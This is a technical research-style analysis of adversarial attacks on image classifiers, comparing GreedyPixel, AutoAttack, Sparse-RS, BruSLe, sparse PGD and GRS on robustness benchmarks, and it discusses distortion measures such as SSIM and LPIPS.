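If pictures that the models already misclassified count as successes, GreedyPixel causes only a little over half of its reported successes. It adds 8.8, 7.1 and 11.4 percentage points to the three models' error rates, and AutoAttack adds 9.1, 7.3 and 11.9. The original error rates come from RobustBench, which uses the full test set of 10,000 pictures, so the figures for Wang and colleagues' 1,000 pictures could differ by a percentage point or so.

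GreedyPixel still causes about 96% of the extra errors that AutoAttack does, a difference of only two to five pictures in 1,000. MCG causes 85–88%. These results are good evidence that GreedyPixel, with a budget of 20,000 queries, is nearly as strong as a white-box attack on defended CIFAR-10 models. AutoAttack is a demanding standard, since RobustBench lists no attack that does better on any of the three models.

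However, the change limit makes the test easier for the models, which were trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, twice the limit that Wang and colleagues used. At 4/255, AutoAttack can turn only 7–12% of the pictures into errors, which leaves little room for attacks to differ. At 8/255, it causes about twice as many errors in total, so a larger gap could appear.

Square Attack, a black-box search, can lower accuracy much less than AutoAttack does. On one defended CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, Croce and Hein found that Square Attack alone lowered accuracy from 89.69% to 66.63%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 59.53%. Square Attack therefore caused about three-quarters as many extra errors as AutoAttack. On a defended ImageNet model at 4/255, Square Attack lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 46.8%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 27.6%, so Square Attack caused less than half as many extra errors.

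Wang and colleagues tested defences only on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, GreedyPixel could not match AutoAttack within 20,000 queries even on undefended networks, and defended networks would probably be harder.

### Purification and detection

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans each picture before classification. The version in this test, DiffPure, adds random noise to the picture, then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The small adversarial changes should disappear along with the noise.

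GreedyPixel succeeded against this defence on 23.4% of pictures without using the target's gradient and on 25.4% when using it. AutoAttack succeeded on 21.5% and MCG on 13.2%. GreedyPixel continued searching after the first misclassification, which lowers the margin and may help a wrong label survive the cleaning. But the gap of about two percentage points between the black-box version and AutoAttack could be due to chance.

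Purification itself also causes errors. SQBA succeeded on 17.5% of pictures with the defence and 13.0% without it. Wizwand's *Adversarial Defense on CIFAR-10 (test)*, which collects published results, lists this method's accuracy on untouched pictures as 89.71%. That would mean about 10% of pictures were misclassified before any attack, although such a collection is weaker evidence than a direct measurement. GreedyPixel would then have added about 13 percentage points.

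The random noise also makes AutoAttack a less certain standard. Wang, Pang and colleagues describe it as reliable for defences without randomness, such as adversarial training. For random defences, Croce and Hein modified it to average 20 gradients for each APGD step and to let Square Attack accept a change only if it lowered the average margin over 20 runs.

GreedyPixel would also have to average its scores if it queried a random defence directly. With 20 runs for each candidate, a pixel would take 160 queries, so a budget of 20,000 would cover only 125 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. The randomness also adds to the defender's computation, because purification needs at least tens of times as much as an ordinary run of the classifier.

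The last defence was a detector meant to reject adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues trained it on pictures from seven attacks, including APGD and Square Attack, and set it to reject 5% of untouched pictures. At this setting it missed about nine in ten adversarial examples from each attack tested, rejecting 8.5% of GreedyPixel's, 7.9% of MCG's and 10.6% of AutoAttack's. The slightly higher rate for AutoAttack could be chance, or could come from the use of APGD's pictures in training.

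## Comparison when only a fixed number of pixels may change

GreedyPixel comes close to AutoAttack on defended CIFAR-10 models when every colour value may change slightly. It does much worse under a pixel budget, where the attacker may change at most k pixels but can give each any colour. The best attacks under this limit repeatedly swap some of their changed pixels for others. Even one that chooses its pixels at random leaves far fewer pictures correctly classified than GreedyPixel.

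### Why the gradient is less reliable here

A pixel budget allows large changes to each chosen pixel, and a gradient predicts the effects of large changes poorly. In an invented example, raising one red value by t, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes the margin by −0.4t + t². The gradient at the original colour is −0.4, so it predicts a change of −0.4t.

| Rise in red | Predicted change in margin | Actual change in margin |
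|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | −0.0063 | −0.0060 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | +0.05 |

The prediction for the small step is off by about 4%. The prediction for the large step has the wrong sign, so an attack that followed it would make the classifier more certain of the right answer.

The pixel budget also interferes with PGD's steps. After each step, the projection has to undo the changes at all but k pixels, whereas under a change limit it only trims values that have gone too far. With k = 20 on CIFAR-10, it cancels the changes at 1,004 of the 1,024 pixels, and the 20 that remain may not lower the margin. PGD also cannot move gradually from one set of k pixels to another, because an image halfway between them could have up to 2k changed pixels.

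Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters in *Sparse-RS*, using 500 ImageNet pictures and k = 50. PGD₀, a version of PGD with this kind of projection, raised an undefended ResNet-50's error rate to 81.2%. Their own attack, Sparse-RS, raised it to 95.8% with 10,000 queries and no gradient.

### Searches that use only scores

Sparse-RS starts by choosing k pixels at random and randomly setting each of their colour values to 0 or 255. It then repeats three steps.

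1. Restore the original colours of some of the changed pixels, chosen at random.
2. Choose the same number of unchanged pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the new picture if the margin has fallen, and otherwise go back to the old one.

The swaps become smaller as the search goes on. With k = 20 and the settings commonly used for robust models, the first swaps replace 16 pixels, while late ones replace one or two.

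Sparse-RS changes all k allowed pixels from the first query. GreedyPixel starts from the original picture and needs 400 queries to test 50 pixels. On an undefended VGG-16 with k = 150, Sparse-RS succeeded on every picture, with an average of 171 queries and a median of 25. Sparse-RS can also restore a pixel in a later swap if changing it turned out to be useless.

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024) introduced another score-based attack, BruSLe, in *BruSLeAttack*. According to *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026), BruSLe takes its replacement pixels from an artificial image and selects them by Bayesian search. Such a search estimates how promising each choice is and updates the estimates after every query. Vo and colleagues say in their conference slides that BruSLe outperforms Sparse-RS within 10,000 queries. *Random Logit Scaling*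 (2026), a paper on a defence against score-based attacks, still treats BruSLe as the state of the art among sparse attacks of this kind. It tested BruSLe with 10 and 30 pixels on CIFAR-10 and with 100 and 300 on ImageNet.

### Sparse PGD, sAA and σ-zero

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) adapts PGD to a pixel budget by separating the choice of pixels from the choice of colours. The attack stores a colour change and a rating for every pixel. The k pixels with the highest ratings take their stored changes, and the others keep their original colours. Each step uses the gradient to update the changes and the ratings. A small shift in the ratings usually leaves the same k pixels on top, so the attack draws new random ratings when the selection has not changed for three steps.

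Sparse PGD has two versions. The projected version updates the stored colours of only the k selected pixels. The unprojected version updates the colours of all pixels, so when a pixel is selected later, the attack has already updated its colour. Neither version is always better, and neither checks whether a step has lowered the margin.

On CIFAR-10 with k = 20, Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was usually stronger against models trained to resist small changes to every pixel, while sparse PGD was usually stronger against models trained to resist changes of limited total length. Sparse PGD also did better on most models when the attacks could take fewer than about 1,000 steps. Zhong and Liu therefore built sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which runs both versions of sparse PGD and then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each. Like AutoAttack, it counts a success if any of these attacks changes the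 label.

The case for including a score-based search is strongest on sAT and sTRADES, two networks that Zhong and Liu trained on adversarial examples from sparse PGD. Sparse-RS reduced sAT's robust accuracy to 36.2%, while sparse PGD left it at 75.3% or more, which on its own would suggest a very strong defence. On sTRADES, the figures were 61.8% for Sparse-RS and 81.7% for sparse PGD.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, look for the smallest number of changes that causes an error, instead of setting k in advance. Counting the changed values gives no useful gradient, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value moves at all. σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth formula in which a change of d to one colour value counts as

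d² / (d² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack also cancels all changes below a threshold, which it raises while the picture fools the classifier and lowers otherwise.

In the main fixed-budget tests by Cinà and colleagues, σ-zero had the highest or joint highest success rate in 22 of 26 settings, ahead of Sparse-RS and sparse PGD. The budgets limited colour values rather than pixels, so when σ-zero altered all three colours of one pixel, this counted as three changes instead of one. Sparse-RS was also limited to only 2,000 queries.

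### GRS: suggestions from the gradient, decisions from a query

Sparse PGD follows the gradient even where it is misleading, while Sparse-RS does not use it at all, though it would sometimes help. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two approaches in an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). GRS swaps pixels as Sparse-RS does, but uses the gradient to set their new colours and to help choose which pixels to swap.

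1. Give every unchanged pixel an "add score", the largest drop in the margin that the gradient predicts from changing it.
2. Give every changed pixel a "drop score", the amount by which its change seems to be lowering the margin now.
3. Draw pixels to add, favouring high add scores, and the same number to restore, favouring low drop scores.
4. Set each new pixel to the extreme colour that the gradient's signs indicate.
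5. Run the classifier on the result and keep it only if the margin has fallen.

The add score accounts for how far each colour can still move. If x is a colour's current value between 0 and 1 and g is its gradient entry, the largest predicted drop for that colour is the larger of −g(1 − x) and gx. The add score is the sum of these drops over the three colours.

GRS draws pixels at random, favouring those with better scores. It standardises the scores to z, the number of standard deviations above the average, and draws each pixel with a probability proportional to e^(z/T). A lower temperature T makes the draw follow the ranking more closely. At T = 4, which GRS uses for adding, a pixel three standard deviations above the average is about twice as likely to be drawn as an average one. At T = 1, which it uses for restoring, such a pixel is 20 times as likely to be drawn.

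The two temperatures differ because the gradient is a better guide to which existing changes are useless than to which new ones would be useful. Partway through a search on four robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation between drop scores and the true effects of restoring a pixel was 0.63 to 0.65. Between add scores and the true effects of adding a pixel, it was 0.06 to 0.12. A rank correlation is 1 if two orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. In trials on two of these models, lowering the temperature for adding from 4 to 1 raised the share of pictures the attack failed to break from 7.4% to 13.0% on one and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other. GRS also doesn't propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap, because the scores don't change before then.

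The acceptance rule in step 5 matters most. The earlier model, in which 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful and an attack needs 10 of them among its 20, shows how the difference arises. Suppose the gradient says nothing about which pixels are helpful and the attack accepts every step. The chance that a given set of 20 succeeds is then at most the number of ways to choose 10 pixels out of 20, times the chance that all 10 are helpful:

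184,756 × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

That is about one success in 7 × 10⁷ steps. If the attack keeps only improvements, it can collect the helpful pixels one by one. With j of them already in the set, a random swap improves the picture when it removes one of the 20 − j useless pixels and adds one of the 50 − j helpful pixels still outside. The average wait for such a swap is

(20 × 1,004) / ((20 − j)(50 − j)) steps

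The search takes about 20 steps to find the first helpful pixel and 45 to find the tenth, for a total of about 300 steps for all ten. Real pixels are not simply helpful or useless, but the effect is also large on real networks, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. When GRS accepted every candidate, it failed on 9.1 to 24.0 percentage points more pictures across the five ImageNet models. On the undefended ResNet-50, for example, robust accuracy rose from 3.3% to 27.3%.

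### Results with the same number of pixels

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares GRS with the other attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models. One CIFAR-10 model appears with two pixel budgets, giving 13 CIFAR-10 configurations. Each attack ran on 1,000 or 2,000 pictures per model, and most attacks had 10,000 steps or queries per picture. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The nine robust CIFAR-10 models come from RobustBench and were trained to resist small changes spread over the picture.

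| Attack | Nine robust CIFAR-10 models, k = 20 | Undefended ResNet-50, ImageNet, k = 50 | Four robust ImageNet models, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRS | 3.1–11.8% | 3.3% | 4.0–26.4% |
| sAA (three attacks combined) | 4.7–13.7% | 2.6% | 4.2–28.4% |
| Sparse-RS | 5.8–18.2% | 5.3% | 6.5–40.3% |
| Sparse PGD, projected | 6.3–15.4% | 3.7% | 5.3–30.5% |
| Sparse PGD, unprojected | 5.8–19.5% | 21.9% | 7.6–33.3% |
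| σ-zero | 18.8–37.1% | 5.7% | 5.5–37.2% |
| PGD₀ | 15.1–29.5% | 48.2% | 26.7–55.1% |
| GreedyPixel | 48.2–69.4% | 42.2% | 19.0–58.6% |

GRS is the strongest single attack in most of these tests. In 17 of 18 settings (the 13 CIFAR-10 configurations and the ImageNet models at k = 50), it was stronger than sAA or within one percentage point of it. In eight, it was stronger by more than chance would explain. The exception was a robust CIFAR-10 model, where GRS failed on 6.4% of pictures and sAA on 4.7%. Running GRS for 10,000 steps takes as much computation as 30,000 forward passes, while sAA may need the equivalent of up to 70,000.

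A black-box attacker can use Sparse-RS but not GRS, which requires the target's gradient. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, Sparse-RS's failure rate was only 2.6 to 7.8 percentage points higher than that of GRS, and it used a third of the computation per step. The comparison did not include BruSLe, so it is unknown whether BruSLe would come closer to GRS.

GreedyPixel's failure rate was 41 to 56 percentage points higher than Sparse-RS's on the same nine models. On ImageNet, it was about as strong as PGD₀, but on robust CIFAR-10 models it was much weaker than every other attack. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model with k = 10, GreedyPixel failed on 36.8% of pictures, while GRS and Sparse-RS each failed on 0.1%.

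### Why a fixed list of pixels does so badly

In this test, GreedyPixel visited pixels in an order set by the target model's own gradient, but it could visit only the first k to stay within the budget. Wang and colleagues did not design the method for this restriction.

The restriction prevents GreedyPixel from replacing a poor choice of pixel. At k = 20, one pass takes 160 queries, so 10,000 queries would cover more than 60 passes, but every pass can recolour only the same 20 pixels. In the simple model, if the order were unrelated to which pixels are helpful, the first 20 would contain one helpful pixel on average, and more passes would not add the other nine. The search therefore needs to be able to try new pixels as well as keep only improvements.

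The other results suggest that GreedyPixel's main problem is that it cannot change its set of pixels. Sparse-RS ignores the gradient and still does far better, because it can swap pixels. The version of GRS that accepts every step can also change its pixels, and it did better than GreedyPixel in nine of the ten settings where both have results, despite having a worse acceptance rule. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, for example, it left 26.1% of pictures unbroken, compared with 49.3% for GreedyPixel.

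The pixel order is also unreliable because it comes from the unmodified picture, and large changes can make it outdated faster than small ones. Such rankings can be weak predictors. For GRS, the rank correlation between the predicted and true gains from adding a pixel was 0.11 to 0.28 on the nine robust CIFAR-10 models and −0.17 to 0.12 on the five ImageNet models. On sAT and sTRADES it was −0.24 and −0.17, so pixels with higher scores tended to help less.

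These measurements come from partway through a search, with k pixels already changed, so they do not directly test GreedyPixel's order on the original picture. They do suggest that the top of a ranking can be especially misleading on ImageNet. On a robust ResNet-18, the gradient predicted that changing a pixel in the top 0.1% would lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but such changes raised it by 0.020. The top 0.1% of an ImageNet picture is about 50 pixels, as many as GreedyPixel could visit in this test. GreedyPixel would reject a change that raised the margin, but the pixel would still count as one of the 50 it could visit.

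Another weakness is that the priority map adds up the sizes of the gradient entries regardless of how far each colour value can move. Suppose raising a colour value lowers the margin at a rate of 3 per unit, but the value is already 0.95. It can rise by at most 0.05, for a predicted drop of 0.15. A value of 0.20 with a rate of only 1 per unit can rise by 0.80, for a predicted drop of 0.80. If the other colours have no effect, GreedyPixel visits the pixel with the smaller predicted drop first. This hardly matters at ε = 4/255, because almost every colour value has room to move by four steps.

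No experiment separates these causes, and a fairer restriction might improve GreedyPixel's results. The search could continue down the list until it had accepted k changes, so that rejected pixels would not count. But it accepts any change that lowers the margin, even slightly, so it could use up its k changes on pixels that hardly matter. Zhong and Liu report a similar problem with GreedyFool, a white-box attack that also chooses pixels greedily. Its performance drops sharply when they cut its changes down to a fixed number of pixels.

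### GreedyPixel's higher success rate than BruSLe

Wang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, but in their comparison BruSLe could change at most 50 pixels, while GreedyPixel had no pixel budget and could visit 2,500. With no limit on how far a colour could change, GreedyPixel succeeded on 99.9% of ImageNet pictures against ResNet-50, and BruSLe on 98.0%. Both attacks could make up to 20,000 queries, and GreedyPixel used a surrogate model to decide the order in which it visited pixels.

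The table gives GreedyPixel's average number of visits, each of which takes eight queries. It also gives estimated queries per success, calculated as before and assuming that BruSLe's averages count failures the same way GreedyPixel's do.

| Target | Attack | Pixels | Success rate | Average queries | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | BruSLe | at most 10 changed | 98.7% | 367 | about 110 |
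| | GreedyPixel | about 40 visited | 100.0% | 318 | 318 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | BruSLe | at most 50 changed | 98.0% | 913 | about 520 |
| | GreedyPixel | about 122 visited | 99.9% | 980 | about 960 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Base | BruSLe | at most 50 changed | 98.6% | 1,509 | about 1,250 |
| | GreedyPixel | about 202 visited | 100.0% | 1,620 | 1,620 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | BruSLe | at most 50 changed | 99.3% | 391 | about 250 |
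| | GreedyPixel | about 60 visited | 99.9% | 477 | about 460 |

A visit does not always change the pixel, so GreedyPixel may have changed fewer pixels than it visited. But Wang and colleagues note that BruSLe changed fewer pixels than GreedyPixel. So GreedyPixel's success rate was one to two percentage points higher, but under a much looser limit. BruSLe's few failures also raise its average number of queries a lot. If the estimates are right, its successful attacks needed between a third and about three-quarters as many queries as GreedyPixel's. GreedyPixel was still 1.6 to 4.7 times faster per picture, helped by batching.

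The two sets of results are therefore compatible. GreedyPixel almost always succeeds on an undefended ResNet-50 when it can keep working down its list of pixels, but when limited to the first 50, it fails on 42.2% of pictures, even with the target's own gradient. With the same budget, Sparse-RS fails on about 5% and BruSLe on 2.0%. These figures come from different test pictures and possibly different copies of the network, but the gap is much too large for those differences to explain. BruSLe and Sparse-RS are better choices for an attacker who can change only a few pixels. GreedyPixel is competitive when the number of changed pixels does not matter, for example when the attacker cares more about how visible the changes are overall.

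### Any colour, against adversarially trained models

Wang and colleagues also removed the limit on colour changes in their tests on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The table gives the share of pictures that each model mislabelled, next to the earlier figures for no attack and for changes of up to 4/255.

| Model | No attack | GreedyPixel, 4/255 | BruSLe, any colour, at most 10 pixels | GreedyPixel, any colour, no pixel budget |
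|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 7.6% | 16.4% | 72.5% | 84.6% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 6.9% | 14.0% | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| XCiT-S12 | 9.9% | 21.3% | 57.1% | 93.2% |

These models resist small changes to every pixel much better than large changes to a few. Changing ten pixels with BruSLe causes far more errors than shifting any number of pixels by up to 4/255. Training on few-pixel attacks helps, but GRS with k = 20 still reduces the robust accuracy of sAT to 34.8% and that of sTRADES to 58.0%.

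GreedyPixel's success rates in the last column are hard to interpret because the table doesn't show how many pixels the attack changed. As in the other tests on defended models, it used all 20,000 queries on every picture, enough for two full passes. If it repainted most of a picture in extreme colours, a new label might not be a mistake. But the detector rejected 31.5% of GreedyPixel's examples and 81.9% of BruSLe's, which would be surprising if GreedyPixel had repainted most of each picture.

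Even with this freedom, GreedyPixel left 15.4% of pictures correctly classified by the WideResNet-28-10. Sparse-RS left 5.8% on what appears to be the same model, with 20 pixels and half as many queries. On XCiT-S12, GreedyPixel did better, leaving 6.8% compared with 16.3% for Sparse-RS. The test pictures differed, but the WideResNet result suggests that GreedyPixel sometimes stops making progress when changes are large. Large changes are more likely to affect one another, and GreedyPixel can never fully undo one.

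## Measured distortion and its trade-off with attack success

GreedyPixel alters images far less than AutoAttack does, as measured by SSIM and LPIPS, the two similarity measures that Wang and colleagues report. Much of that difference arises because the two attacks stop at different points.

### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

The simplest measure of distortion, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), depends only on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change to a colour value. For a picture with n colour values on the 0 to 255 scale,

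MSE = (1/n) · Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The result is in decibels (dB), and a higher figure means a smaller change. Here are two ways to alter a 50,176-pixel ImageNet picture.

| Change | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Every colour value moves by 4 levels | 16.0 | 36.1 dB |
| 50 pixels move by 128 levels in each colour | 16.3 | 36.0 dB |

The first picture has faint noise everywhere, while the second has 50 specks and is otherwise unchanged. PSNR is almost the same for both because it ignores where the changes are. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) give blur as another case where PSNR fails, because blur changes a picture's appearance a lot but its squared error only a little.

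The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two pictures in small windows. With μ for the mean of a window, σ² for its variance and σₓᵧ for the covariance between the original window x and the altered window y,

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 on this scale, keep the ratio stable when the other terms are small. The picture's score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

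The variances make SSIM more tolerant of changes in textured areas. Suppose an attack moves each value in a window up or down by 4 levels, in a pattern that leaves the mean unchanged and is unrelated to the window's contents. The formula then reduces to

SSIM = (2σ² + 58.5) / (2σ² + 16 + 58.5)

The same noise gives a score of 0.79 in a flat patch of sky, where σ is 0, and 0.98 in a patch of grass, where σ is 20.

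Averaging over windows also favours attacks that change few pixels. With 7 by 7 pixel windows, each changed pixel lies in at most 49 windows, so 50 changed pixels affect at most 2,450 windows, or about 5% of the total. Even if all those windows scored zero, the average would be about 0.95.

LPIPS, which stands for "learned perceptual image patch similarity", runs both pictures through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal activations. At each position p in layer l, let a and a′ be the lists of activations for the two pictures, scaled to length 1. Then

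LPIPS = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) · Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − a′ₗₚ)‖²

where Nₗ is the number of positions in the layer and ⊙ multiplies each activation difference by its own weight. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights, 1,472 of them for a VGG network, to people's choices about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Identical pictures score 0.

### What the measurements show

The table gives Wang and colleagues' averages for two undefended networks. The first five attacks had a change limit of 4/255. BruSLe could change pixels to any colour, but at most 50 pixels on ImageNet and 10 on CIFAR-10.

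| Attack | ResNet-50 success | ResNet-50 LPIPS | ResNet-50 SSIM | CIFAR-10 LPIPS | CIFAR-10 SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100.0% | 0.0343 | 0.955 | 0.0006 | 0.982 |
| GreedyPixel, target's gradient | 100.0% | 0.0006 | 0.997 | 0.0001 | 0.994 |
| GreedyPixel, surrogate | 60.0% | 0.0002 | about 1 | 0.0002 | 0.995 |
| GFCS | 42.2% | 0.0229 | 0.978 | – | – |
| MCG | – | – | – | 0.0013 | 0.978 |
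| BruSLe | 98.0% | 0.0616 | 0.977 | 0.0168 | 0.876 |
| GreedyPixel, any colour | 99.9% | 0.0232 | 0.985 | 0.0023 | 0.964 |

On ResNet-50, AutoAttack's LPIPS is 57 times that of GreedyPixel with the target's gradient, at the same success rate. The ratio is 26 on the vision transformer and about 20 on VGG19.

The two measures sometimes rank attacks differently. On ResNet-50, BruSLe has a better SSIM than AutoAttack but a much worse LPIPS. BruSLe changes 50 pixels and leaves most SSIM windows untouched, while AutoAttack adds a little noise to nearly all of them. An attack can therefore look better or worse depending on which measure its designers choose.

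LPIPS values are also hard to compare between datasets. AutoAttack's LPIPS is more than 50 times higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although the limit on changes is the same. Zhang and colleagues fitted LPIPS to 64-by-64-pixel patches, which are larger than a whole CIFAR-10 image.

### When each attack stops

GreedyPixel stops at the first misclassification, so it leaves most of an ImageNet image unchanged. With a surrogate model and a cap of 20,000 queries, it visits about 1,640 pixels on average, or 3% of the image.

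AutoAttack does not minimise its changes, because APGD searches for the highest loss anywhere within the limit. In the ImageNet examples that Wang and colleagues examined, it changed more than four-fifths of the colour values, but only 42% of those changes reached ε. The published shares imply an MSE of about 9, compared with 16 if every value had moved by four levels.

Dong, Chen and colleagues show in *Greedy Fool* how much early stopping can matter. Their white-box attack, GreedyFool, alters more and more pixels until the label changes. Without its later clean-up stage, it altered a median of 32 pixels per ImageNet picture when it stopped at the first error, and 97 when it had to continue until the best wrong class led the right one by 6 logits.

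A fairer comparison would use attacks that search for the smallest change needed to cause an error. AutoAttack includes one, FAB, but APGD left almost no images for it to attack, so FAB barely affected the averages.

Another option is to give AutoAttack a smaller limit. Dong and colleagues ran I-FGSM, a simple gradient attack similar to PGD, against an undefended ImageNet network. It succeeded on 94.6% of pictures at ε = 1/255, 98.6% at 2/255 and 100% at 4/255. AutoAttack would probably also succeed on most pictures at 1/255. No value could then change by more than one level, so its MSE would be at most 1 and its PSNR at least 48.1 dB. GreedyPixel with a surrogate visits about 2,875 pixels on average when nearly every attack can run until it succeeds. If it changes all of them by four levels in each colour, its MSE is 0.92 and its PSNR 48.5 dB, which would be an advantage of at most 0.4 dB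 over AutoAttack.

GreedyPixel would probably keep some of its advantage in LPIPS if AutoAttack were run at ε = 1/255. LPIPS adds up squared differences, so for very small changes it should fall roughly with the square of ε. AutoAttack's LPIPS would then drop from 0.0343 to about 0.002, still three or four times GreedyPixel's 0.0006.

The drop could be smaller, because LPIPS grows more slowly than the square of the limit at larger limits. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) measured the LPIPS of adversarial examples made to fool detectors of AI-generated images. It was 0.09 at ε = 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, so each doubling of ε multiplied it by 2.7 or less instead of 4. At a factor of 2.7 per doubling, AutoAttack's LPIPS would still be about 0.005 at 1/255, eight times GreedyPixel's. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that most of the 57-fold gap comes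 from the large limit and the different stopping rules.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, found the same problem in attacks that make their examples on a surrogate. At ε = 16/255, plain PGD had an LPIPS of 0.155 and succeeded on 32% of images, while OPS, a stronger attack, had an LPIPS of 0.293 and succeeded on 96%. When Dai and colleagues varied ε from 2/255 to 32/255, the stronger attacks reached PGD's 32% success rate with a much smaller ε and less distortion. They therefore recommend comparing attacks at equal success rates.

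Dai and colleagues also reduced distortion without changing ε, by adding a penalty on the largest change to any colour value. This seems to leave fewer values at the limit. For MI-FGSM, a gradient attack with momentum, the penalty lowered LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and slightly raised the success rate, from 42.9% to 44.2%. Two attacks with the same ε and almost the same success rate can therefore differ considerably in distortion.

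### Easy pictures and low averages

GreedyPixel's LPIPS of 0.0002 on ResNet-50 comes from the run with a cap of 20,000 queries. When Wang and colleagues raised the cap, LPIPS and the success rate both rose.

| Query cap | Success rate | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60.0% | 0.0002 |
| 50,000 | 89.2% | 0.0004 |
| 100,000 | 98.1% | 0.0005 |
| 400,000 | 99.9% | 0.0005 |

A higher cap makes no difference to the 600 pictures on which the attack had already succeeded, because the search stops at the same point as before. The other 400 must account for the whole rise, and their average LPIPS must end up at roughly 0.001.

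This holds whether or not the averages include failed attacks, although they probably do. OPS makes its examples without querying the target, and Wang and colleagues report the same LPIPS for it, 0.0233, on all three ImageNet networks. Its success rate on those networks ranged from 6.4% to 48.4%, so an average over successes alone would almost certainly have differed between them.

The LPIPS of 0.0002 is therefore low partly because the search failed on hard pictures. This also makes the surrogate version of GreedyPixel seem to produce less visible changes than the version with the target's gradient, which had an LPIPS of 0.0006 but succeeded on every picture. At nearly equal success rates, the surrogate version's LPIPS is 0.0005, compared with 0.0006 for the gradient version. Even the hard pictures have an LPIPS far below AutoAttack's average, so easy pictures explain little of the gap between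 GreedyPixel and AutoAttack.

### Fewer pixels, or a fresh map

An attacker can reduce distortion further by limiting GreedyPixel to the highest-priority pixels in its map. The search can also recompute the map at regular intervals and restart from the new highest-priority pixel. Wang and colleagues tested both options on the undefended CIFAR-10 network with ε = 4/255.

| Version | Surrogate's map: success | SSIM | Target's map: success | SSIM |
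|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of pixels | 29.9% | 0.998 | 50.3% | 0.997 |
| Top 30% of pixels | 86.1% | 0.997 | 90.3% | 0.995 |
| Top 50% of pixels | 97.6% | 0.996 | 98.6% | 0.994 |
| New map every 100 visits | 40.0% | 0.998 | 97.4% | 0.995 |
| New map every 300 visits | 91.6% | 0.996 | 99.7% | 0.994 |
| New map every 500 visits | 98.8% | 0.996 | 100.0% | 0.994 |
| All pixels, one map | 100.0% | 0.995 | 100.0% | 0.994 |

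LPIPS was 0.0002 or less in every row. The gains in SSIM were also small, and the attack succeeded much less often where they were largest. With a new map from the target every 300 visits, the attack succeeded on almost every picture, but its SSIM was no better than with one map.

With a surrogate, refreshing the map every 100 visits cut success from 100% to 40.0%. Intervals of 100, 300 and 500 visits correspond to about 10%, 29% and 49% of a CIFAR-10 image's pixels, and their success rates are only slightly higher than those of searches limited to the top 10%, 30% and 50%. The new maps therefore seem to rank many of the same pixels first, so that the search keeps returning to them instead of trying others.

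By contrast, refreshing the target's own map every 100 visits gave 97.4% success, compared with 50.3% for the top 10% of pixels. GreedyPixel chooses changes for their effect on the target, so they probably alter the target's gradient much more than the surrogate's. A new map from the target can then identify pixels that have become more useful, while a new map from the surrogate changes little.

### Larger changes to each pixel

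Raising ε makes the attack succeed more often and with fewer queries, but it also increases distortion. When Wang and colleagues removed the limit on colour changes, GreedyPixel's LPIPS on ResNet-50 rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0002 to 0.0232. On the vision transformer it reached 0.0341, slightly above AutoAttack's 0.0333 at ε = 4/255. An attacker with few queries may therefore have to give up low distortion, GreedyPixel's main advantage.

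BruSLe's LPIPS was higher still, at 0.058 to 0.064 on the three ImageNet networks, even though it changed fewer pixels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to where the changed pixels are.

*RAID* reports that for changes spread over the whole picture, image quality measured by SSIM fell from 0.85 at ε = 8/255 to 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. Eddoubi and colleagues do not call even the smallest of these changes imperceptible, because a low LPIPS shows only that the measured distortion is low.

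### Hiding changes in texture

Changes are harder to see on edges and textures than on a plain background, which is another reason Wang and colleagues give for using adversarially trained surrogates. However, the priority map does not measure texture, so the search can still change a pixel in a clear sky if its gradient is large.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, set a separate limit for every colour value, based on how much the picture varies around it. For each value they compute two standard deviations, one from the value and its left and right neighbours, and one from the value and those above and below. With s for the smaller of the two, the local variation is σ = √s, and the new value must be

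x′ = (1 + λσ) · x, with λ between −κ and κ

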